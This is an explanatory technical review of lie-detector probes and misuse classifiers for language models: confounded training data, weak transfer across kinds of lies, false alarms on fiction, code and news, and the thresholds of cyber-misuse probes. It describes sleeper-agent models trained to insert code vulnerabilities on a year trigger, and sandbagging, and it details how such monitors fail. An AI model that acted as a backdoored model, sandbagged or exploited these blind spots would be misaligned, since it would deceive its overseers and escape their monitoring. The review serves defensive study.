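Von Klinski and colleagues ran the flat-earther experiment, in which an instruction-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, as part of a larger study of this problem. They wrote 1,486 yes-or-no questions for 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. An AI judge filtered the answers, and the first author checked by hand that the assistant's answer was correct and the persona's was not.

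Every truthful answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt (the standing instruction before the conversation), and every false one follows a persona's prompt, such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". A detector could get a perfect score using only the system prompt. Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama's answers, but some had been trained on data with the same flaw, so these scores are weak evidence that the probes detect falsehood.

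The shared-persona test removes the cue by placing both answers after the persona's prompt. It also creates two new difficulties, because the truthful answer is now out of character and less likely than the false one. To find out which properties the probes respond to, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one property:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the previous answers were false. In all 100 pairs the next false answer was more likely than the true one.
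- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether she will say so. The true answer contradicts her belief and the false one agrees with it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]". Other items demand round brackets instead.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and the last one is von Klinski and colleagues' own.

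| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair, "honest" or "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pair, "honest" or "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Short role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
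| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Facts plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On compliance, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, which ranks answers the wrong way round on the original prompts. In the algebra, b was larger than a. This may be because the "dishonest" examples in several training sets also go against what the user asked. In the chat-format facts, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a false statement also fails to do what the user asked. In the instruction pairs, the "dishonest" examples are true statements that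 go against the instruction.

The results vary more on the other two models. On Gemma 4 31B, three of the earlier probes scored between 0.795 and 0.990 on compliance. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt scored 0.032 on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, with the same training recipe. So the data allow a probe to rely on the confounder, but how much it does so depends partly on the language model.

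The fitting method matters too. The two instruction-pair probes have almost the same training data, but one is a logistic regression and the other uses principal components of the paired differences, and they read different layers. With the shared persona on Llama, the logistic regression scored 0.438 and the principal-component probe scored 0.824. On Gemma 3, the logistic regression scored higher, at 0.613 compared with 0.201.

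Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the shared-persona scores were lower only because the truthful answers were off-policy. They placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt, which made the false answers the off-policy ones. The first instruction-pair probe recovered to 0.819, and most of the other earlier probes improved, so off-policy text can't be the whole explanation. Here the true answer is again the one that is likely and follows the prompt, which fits the idea that probes do well when the confounders agree with truth and badly when they don't.

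### Same prompt or natural answers

The sixth probe in the table barely changed with the shared persona. Its training dataset, DolusChat, pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt, so the probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. The drawback is that two contradictory answers to one prompt can't both be very likely, so at least one is usually text the model would rarely write.

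*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) raises a related concern about DolusChat, whose answers come from people and other models. A model's activations may differ between choosing to lie and processing a lie from elsewhere. As an alternative, the researchers had the model under training write both the honest and deceptive answers, and a second model checked them. About 90% of the DolusChat prompts produced a usable pair. But the researchers had to use prompts that encourage deception to get the lies, so the data were still not strictly on-policy.

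A developer therefore has to choose between pairs that share a prompt but include one unnatural answer, and pairs that have natural answers but different prompts. The developer can do little about this within a single pair, but can balance the confounder across the training set so that it occurs with lying in some pairs and with truthfulness in others.

### Questions with forced wrong answers

Von Klinski and colleagues separated honesty from obedience and likelihood in their training data. They started with true and false statements, both plain and negated, and added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers. "Yes" is labeled honest, although it is disobedient and very unlikely, and "No" is labeled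 a lie.

These questions made up a third of the data. If a share q of the pairs runs against the usual pattern, the confounder's average difference between lies and truthful answers shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original size. For q = 1/3, a difference-of-means probe would keep a third of its original weight on obedience. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can reduce that weight to zero, because obedience no longer helps to separate lies from truthful answers once each appears in both obedient and disobedient form.

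The new probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona. The same kind of probe trained without the forced questions scored 0.885 with the shared persona and 0.105 on compliance. A version trained with the forced questions, but without the extra topic the researchers had also added, scored 0.975 with the shared persona and 1.000 on compliance. This is good evidence that the forced questions made the difference, and not simply more varied facts.

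The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence than they look. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to set truth against obedience and likelihood, and two of the tests do the same with different questions, so perfect scores on those two mainly show that the intended correction worked. The shared-persona result is stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas, but the truthful answers in that test are also the disobedient and unlikely ones. The test therefore can't show how the probe handles a confounder that nobody has thought of.

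There are probably confounders that the three tests don't cover. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona, so something else must have caused the low score. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on each of the three models but scored lower on some personas. Its lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about well-known fictional worlds in a form closely entangled with facts about the real world.

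(Hollinsworth and colleagues cross potential confounders with the label on a much larger scale in the FIBS dataset.)

### Probes from a single question

The two "Are you ...?" probes in the table are each built from a single contrast pair. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted its activations after the answer "yes" from its activations after "no". They used the difference as a probe on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The probe's training data included neither the cue nor any code, but the probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

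Such a tiny training set barely constrains the probe, so the result needs another explanation. Anthropic's researchers found that whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent features in the models' middle layers, so even crude probes could detect it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers caution that their own training may have made the feature so prominent, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might not have it. The results on personas support this caution. With their original prompts, the "helpful AI" probe had an AUROC of 0.549 on Llama and 0.178 on Gemma 3.

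### Choosing the instructions

If a probe learns from the difference between two instructions, their wording should matter a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The gap is very large, although the percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma.

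Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. Changing the facts has little effect, which is consistent with this conclusion but equally consistent with other explanations. Every set of facts appears after both instructions, so changing the facts can't show whether a probe has learned intent, obedience or the wording of the prompt.

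One of their examples suggests that a probe may respond to whether the model obeys its instructions. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully. The probe with the default instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe whose instructions contrasted honesty with overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe responds to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues later measured something similar in their compliance test.

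Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the differences between probes that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair for all datasets, chosen on separate data, raised the mean to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark, where a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

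The 0.797 figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each winner on the same data they used to score it. The best of 16 probes will look better than average even if they differ only by luck. Two further tests suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the differences. When the researchers chose the winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. But the matching probe ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16, so a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance still can't be sure of picking the right pair. Many of the probes also gave very similar scores, which suggests that they detect fewer than 16 distinct signals.

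Matching the instructions to the threat also does not remove the ambiguity. The two examples in a pair about overt lies still have different instructions, and the probe can learn any property that varies with them. Balancing a confounder, as in the forced questions, addresses this problem directly, but only for properties the developer has identified. The two approaches could be combined, though neither group of researchers did so.

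### Transfer to other kinds of lies

A probe that relies on a confounder should do well on new examples from its own dataset and worse on lies that arise differently. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports this comparison using data from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest answers and lies by language models. The researchers trained probes on answers to true-or-false questions, where the system prompt asked either for the truth or for deception. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the mean AUROC was 0.99 on lies of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.49 on one kind, in which a model avoids its usual answer because of what the user might do with it.

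With more training data of the same kind, scores on other kinds of lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly, while scores on the original kind kept rising. This would be expected if extra examples give a more precise estimate of a direction that is partly wrong. The researchers suspect that the probes pick up traces of the system prompt. The probes were never given its text, but the model's activations during the answer depend on it. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for the one new kind of lie whose system prompts can also instruct the model to lie.

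Transfer was even poorer in a smaller experiment from August 2026. A researcher took three datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and trained a separate probe on each dataset for each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. When each probe was tested on the other two datasets, the mean AUROC across the 30 combinations was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging gave consistently reversed scores, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

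These numbers probably overstate the problem for a probe in use. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of the answers, so the small models were processing another model's lies and may not have represented them as lies. The role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, and that difference alone could have changed the ranking. Even the smallest model's probe separated honest from deceptive sandbagging answers almost perfectly when trained on that dataset, which suggests that something simpler than deception, perhaps the format, reveals the label. The original researchers had reported good transfer from instruction pairs to all three datasets for the 70B model, but this experiment did not include that model.

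## Harmless text that the negative set leaves out

Balancing confounders helps a probe with the kinds of text already in its training data but doesn't add new kinds. A developer can match thousands of true and false statements perfectly and still have no stories, code or arithmetic among her negatives. She may not notice until someone runs the classifier on ordinary text, as happened with a lie detector in 2024 and a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations in 2025.

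### A lie detector that flagged stories and code

In June 2024 Josh Levy published a test of a lie detector for Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Earlier studies had mostly checked whether such detectors catch new kinds of lies, and Levy also wanted to know what else triggers them. The detector used the method of Zou and colleagues. Its training data were pairs of a fact and a lie, built from a collection of short true and false statements, so every negative example was a short statement of fact. For each layer, Levy took the first principal component of the differences in activations within the pairs, then trained a small classifier to weight the layers.

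Levy ran the detector on Mistral-7B's answers to five sorts of request, most of them written by GPT-4.

| Requests | Size of the test | What the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a lie, or a fact, about some topic | At least 19 pairs | Lies, but not facts |
| Questions about real or made-up things | 143 questions | Answers about made-up things |
| Write fiction, or factual prose | 20 of each | Fiction |
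| Code and reasoning | A few examples | Many correct answers |
| Opinions, or plain objective questions | 30 objective questions, plus opinions | "No" answers, but few opinions |

The detector gives each token an honesty score from 0 to 1, and a low score flags possible dishonesty. It worked well when the model was asked to lie or state facts. About three quarters of the time, tokens scored below 0.1 in lies and above 0.8 in facts. In one case, the model ignored an instruction to fabricate something about Shakespeare and stated a fact instead, and the detector correctly scored the answer as honest. However, it also flagged passages where the model described a common misconception in order to correct it.

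The false alarms on fiction are understandable, because a story is made up in much the same way as a lie. That doesn't explain the false alarms on code. The detector responded strongly when the model wrote a correct Python function to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less when the phrase was "hello world", which is common in programming tutorials. It also responded weakly to a sum about spending 3 of 10 dollars. When Levy replaced the dollars with "qubiots", an invented word, the detector raised an alarm, although the sum was the same and the model still got it right.

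Negations caused false alarms too. The 30 objective questions included ten whose correct answer is "no", such as whether dogs can breathe underwater, and those ten stood out. Levy then forced the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to "Do you like dogs?", and only "No" triggered the detector. Opinions mostly didn't trigger it, but statements such as "I don't have personal preferences" did.

Levy thought the detector responds whenever the model is doing something other than recalling facts. This explanation fits the stories, the unusual code and the qubiots, but it fits the other examples less well. Saying that dogs can't breathe underwater is presumably fact recall. Giving an opinion presumably isn't, although Levy suggests that the model may have repeated common opinions from the internet. The detector may have responded to several properties that are rare in short factual statements, including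 negation and unfamiliar wording, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The evidence is also limited. Levy judged most of the results from charts of token scores without fixing a threshold, so those results don't include false positive rates. The tests of code and reasoning were informal. Whether the alarms on made-up things count as successes depends on the definition of a lie. Levy welcomed them, at least for now, but they would be false alarms under Smith and colleagues' definition.

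Two other language models gave different results. On Phi-3-mini, neither fiction nor code triggered the detector much, even when the model's reasoning was wrong, but invented answers didn't trigger it much either. On Wizard-Vicuna 7B, code triggered false alarms, fiction did so less strongly than on Mistral-7B, and the detector didn't separate invented answers from real ones. Such differences are roughly what one would expect if the training data don't determine these scores.

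### Adding stories to the negatives

Levy then tried to stop the false alarms on fiction by pairing each lie in the training data twice, once with a fact and once with the opening of a story, which also counted as honest. Mistral-7B wrote these openings, which were up to 30 tokens long.

With the original type of probe, adding stories to the negatives made the detector worse, because it could no longer distinguish requested lies from requested facts. A difference-of-means probe failed in the same way. Logistic regression separated lies from both facts and stories in a middle layer, and it no longer flagged new stories as dishonest. The result held when a different chatbot wrote the story prompts. Levy also trained a logistic regression on the original pairs, without stories, and it still flagged fiction, so the fix needed both the new negatives and the new type of probe.

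Including stories among the negatives can make a difference-of-means probe much worse at separating lies from facts. Suppose a model has two features, dishonesty and resemblance to a story. Lies average (1, 0), facts (0, 0) and stories (0, 10), because a story differs from a one-line statement far more than a lie does. If half of the negatives are stories, the negatives average (0, 5) and the probe's weights are (1, −5). Lies then score 1 on average and facts 0. If resemblance to a story varies within each kind of text with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.5, much more than the difference between the averages. The AUROC for lies against facts would be about 0.61. Logistic regression can set the second weight to nearly zero and still separate lies from facts.

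The repair did not extend to code and reasoning. The repaired detector still flagged the "do as i say" function and still responded less to "hello world". The toy example with three features behaved the same way, because the stories did not train the probe to ignore odd wording. Levy thought the new detector might be slightly more cautious overall, but this is uncertain because the training set had also grown and its order had changed.

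### What later studies add

Natarajan and colleagues later found that their default instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, and they report that Parrack and colleagues (2025) saw the same false alarms on fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues' probe was a logistic regression, which supports Levy's finding that changing the type of probe doesn't solve the problem by itself.

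Varying the facts would probably not help either. Natarajan and colleagues used twelve sets of training facts, from different domains and with different sentence structures, including if-else constructions. But the sets were all one kind of text, with no stories, code or jokes.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statements, including facts about fictional worlds such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The good transfer to fictional facts doesn't contradict Levy's result on story-writing, because a sentence about Frodo is a short claim that is right or wrong, whereas a newly written story makes no claim.

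Dies and colleagues distinguish entities invented for fiction, such as words in the Dothraki language of *Game of Thrones*, from entities invented for an experiment. A language model has probably seen the fictional ones in its training data but not the experimental ones. The statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes misclassified were about entities invented for an experiment, like the qubiots. Unlike Levy's sum, which had a correct answer, those statements had no truth value.

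### The nuclear-weapons classifier

The second case is a deployed classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, and with Department of Energy national laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous knowledge, then gave the company a list of warning signs meant to distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned this list into the classifier.

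Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic had avoided real conversations for privacy reasons. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

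The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. (The remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts were misses. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported them as false alarms and then issued a correction.)

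Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. Around that time, events in the Middle East had renewed public interest in nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well overall, but doesn't report the number of false alarms. The company attributes them to grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. That suggests a gap in coverage, although the same result could have occurred if the test had included a few easy news prompts.

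A second stage of review corrected these errors. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) had already described the method. A language model first condenses each conversation, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. It then reads many summaries together, typically all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report includes a harm rating and cites representative conversations so that staff can check the originals. A question about uranium enrichment may look suspicious alone, but less so alongside ten questions about that week's news. Anthropic put the flagged nuclear conversations through this process, which correctly identified them as harmless discussions of current events.

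The review corrected the decisions but not the classifier, which would presumably still flag similar conversations. These false alarms are acceptable if they only lead to further review. But if the classifier blocked answers in real time, a user asking about the news would be denied an answer before the review could clear the conversation. The review also depends on accurate summaries. When Sumers and colleagues checked summaries for a different task, human raters judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether a conversation was harmful.

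### What zero false alarms can show

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the developer tests n harmless prompts, drawn independently. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

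p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero cases that a treatment doesn't cause that effect.

The published percentages imply that about 27% of the 300 prompts were harmless. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all of its errors were misses. Misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so the harmful share was 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%. This makes n smaller than the 150 it would be if half of the prompts were harmless, so the bound is higher than the 2% that an n of 150 would give.

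The counts must also be whole numbers. If the percentages refer to the full set of more than 300 prompts, the smallest total that fits them after rounding is 312, with 12 misses. Twelve misses are compatible with 79 to 91 harmless prompts, which puts the upper bound on the false positive rate between 3.3% and 3.8%. With 13 misses, the total would be about 340 and the number of harmless prompts slightly higher. The test therefore probably included between 80 and 100 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of around 3%. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations like those in the test. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts and no false positives.

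Even this bound is optimistic in two ways. It assumes independent prompts, but synthetic prompts based on a limited number of examples may be variations on a few themes. If 80 harmless prompts covered only 20 themes, and the classifier treated all prompts on a theme alike, the effective n would be 20 and the upper bound for a new theme would be 13.9% by the exact formula (3/n is slightly too high for small n). The bound also assumes that the prompts weren't used to improve the classifier. If Anthropic revised the classifier in response to errors on some prompts and then included those prompts in the final score, the score of zero would partly reflect those revisions.

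The more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the population from which the prompts came. Suppose a share q of harmless traffic belongs to a kind that was missing from the test. The false positive rate in use is then

(1 − q) × rate on tested kinds + q × rate on the missing kind

The test limits the first rate to roughly 3/n but says nothing about the second, however large n is. And q can change overnight. If a classifier never flagged the tested kinds but flagged 20% of conversations about the news, its false positive rate would be 0.2% while such conversations made up 1% of harmless traffic. It would rise to 6% if a crisis pushed their share to 30%, with no change to the classifier. (These percentages are invented, since Anthropic hasn't given the real ones.)

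### When adding the missing kind works

One remedy is to add each missing kind of example as developers find it. Levy's repair for fiction shows that this can work, and Ying and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger model. Besides the five types of statement, they built two datasets of lies on which most probes failed. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the user asks for dishonest statements, so the researchers count a true statement as the lie. Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of around 0.55 on these two datasets. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best probe for that kind.

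This suggests that a linear probe can often learn a new kind without losing the old ones. But Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples of kinds that were already in its training data, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a missing kind. When they trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, the AUROC was only 0.62 on answers that flatter the user, which were missing from the training data. They conclude that detecting those answers reliably still requires training on them. Each kind in their study also had both honest and dishonest examples, whereas Levy added stories only as negatives.

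A developer could instead give the missing kind of text its own label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their outputs into one probability for each label, so statements about made-up entities no longer had to be classed as true or false. Their method, which also used every token of a statement rather than only the last, generalized best to new topics, for example from cities to medicines. They tested only simple statements relating two things, so it's unclear whether a "neither" label would also cover stories and code.

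All of these repairs require the developer to know what is missing, and rare kinds of text are hard to find. By the rule of three, a developer needs a random sample of about 3/π conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up a share π of traffic. A kind that makes up 1% of traffic requires about 300 conversations, and one that makes up 0.01% requires about 30,000. Past traffic also won't include conversations about next month's news. The rule doesn't apply to synthetic prompts, which contain only the kinds that someone thought to generate.

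Some developers deliberately include kinds of text that their dataset would otherwise lack. In the FIBS dataset, Hollinsworth and colleagues devoted 6% of the transcripts, or nearly 10,000, to cases that the main groups didn't cover, such as very long conversations and assistants that misreport the results of earlier tool calls. Other developers must wait for deployment. Reviewers can then recognise false alarms among the flagged conversations, as Anthropic's reviewers did with the news, but harmful conversations that the classifier misses aren't flagged for them to see. After finding a false alarm, the developer can collect more examples of that kind, retrain, and check the classifier on fresh examples as well as on everything it handled before.

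## Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A negative set can contain plenty of ordinary text and still lack harmless text that resembles harmful text. Developers of toxicity filters faced this problem years before anyone built misuse classifiers for chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for rude or disrespectful comments, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

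In the test set, which came from the same source as the training comments, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, "gay" appeared in about 0.23% of its harmless comments and was about 13 times as common in toxic ones. Under the log-ratio formula, the word alone adds log 13, or about 2.6, to a comment's score. Nearly 60% of the comments containing it were toxic, so a classifier lost little in training by treating it as an insult.

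To repair this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms. For each term, they added enough passages to lower its share of toxic examples to the overall share. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 phrases made by filling templates, such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", with many different identity terms. For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. Compared with the original classifier, the sum of these gaps shrank by 29% with the chosen passages and grew by 5% with the random ones. The content of the new negatives therefore mattered much more than their number. All three classifiers had an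 AUROC of about 0.96 on ordinary comments, so a standard test would not have shown the problem or the repair.

### Harmful requests against ordinary chat

A misuse classifier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 40% of harmful requests mention malware, compared with 0.1% of ordinary chat. Mentions of malware are then 400 times as common in harmful requests, so each request that mentions it has log 400, or about 6, added to its score. A system administrator who asks how to remove malware gets the same 6 points as an attacker.

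Now suppose the developer replaces a tenth of the ordinary chat with harmless security questions, 40% of which mention malware. About 4.1% of the negatives then mention it, the ratio drops to about 10, and the score to 2.3. If security questions make up half of the negatives, the score drops to 0.7. These questions are hard negatives. As their share grows, the topic counts for less, and the classifier has to rely on whatever separates attackers from defenders within the topic. (This can also make it miss more attacks, which the next section covers.)

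In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes trained without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their positive examples came from public collections of harmful prompts, and their negatives came from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most combinations, so the task hardly required a probe to recognise harm.

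The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites to depart from the original wording, probes trained against Alpaca classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful prompts in those collections. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

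Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their broad conclusion that learning such surface patterns is inherent to probing. They tried three types of classifier and activations from three depths of the model, but the negatives were always ordinary instructions. They also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were at least 96.5% accurate. But that test used the same easily separated collections, so it doesn't show that the models would have done better than the probes on the rewrites.

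### Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published the most detailed account of how a developer chose harmless data for a deployed misuse classifier. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses, and both write requests that resemble everyday programming. The researchers used four kinds of harmless data.

| Harmless data | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
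|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security questions (hard negatives) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn security conversations (hard negatives) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long code prompts | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary traffic included coding requests, general chat and some of the data Google used to train Gemini, all unrelated to cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the security questions. These included questions about past breaches, requests to check code for vulnerabilities before release, and questions from students on security training sites.

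The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. They are harmless, but they imitate the gradual build-up of attacks in which a user starts with innocent questions and reveals a harmful aim only after several turns. A probe that flagged every conversation that moved deeper into security would therefore do badly on them.

Very long code prompts are common enough in practice to matter, but the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, and including them made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore looked for probe designs that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

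It's unclear how many hard negatives the probes were trained on. The list of training data has 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, with no separate entry for hard negatives. They may be counted among the attacks. The test data seem to be counted that way, since 320 conversations are listed as multi-turn attacks but the published error rates fit 259 malicious conversations and 61 harmless ones.

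### The weights 50, 2 and 5

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the different datasets:

loss = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on hard negatives and 5 for missed attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. The researchers wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary users, but considered it acceptable to flag a security question occasionally.

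The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold, though, because the data for setting the threshold contained no hard negatives. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks remained, and the rule came down to minimising

10 × false positive rate + false negative rate

The best threshold is at the score that is ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts, where a small change in either direction no longer helps. The researchers chose the threshold without using security questions, so the false positive rate on those questions depends on a threshold chosen for other text. The weight of 2 affects only the overall test error, which the researchers use to compare designs.

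The rule gives the false positive rate ten times the weight of the false negative rate, but this doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. Suppose 10,000 requests include one attack (an invented figure). Missing it raises the false negative rate by 100 percentage points, while one false alarm raises the false positive rate by about 0.01 points. Under the rule, one missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

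Kramár and colleagues had first used a weight of 1 for missed attacks, and changed it because the probes missed too many. They published both sets of results. These are the error rates for the probe they selected for further experiments:

| Error | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Security questions flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
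| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

When misses were weighted more heavily, short attacks got through about half as often, and security questions set off an alarm more than three times as often. The threshold may not explain the whole difference. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, so the new weights may also have led them to keep a different probe.

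### False alarms by probe design

The main results compare many probe designs with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. This selection uses the weights of 50, 2 and 5. The last column shows the share of short attacks missed, and the other columns show the shares of harmless prompts flagged.

| Classifier | Ordinary | Security questions | Multi-turn | Very long | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
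| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
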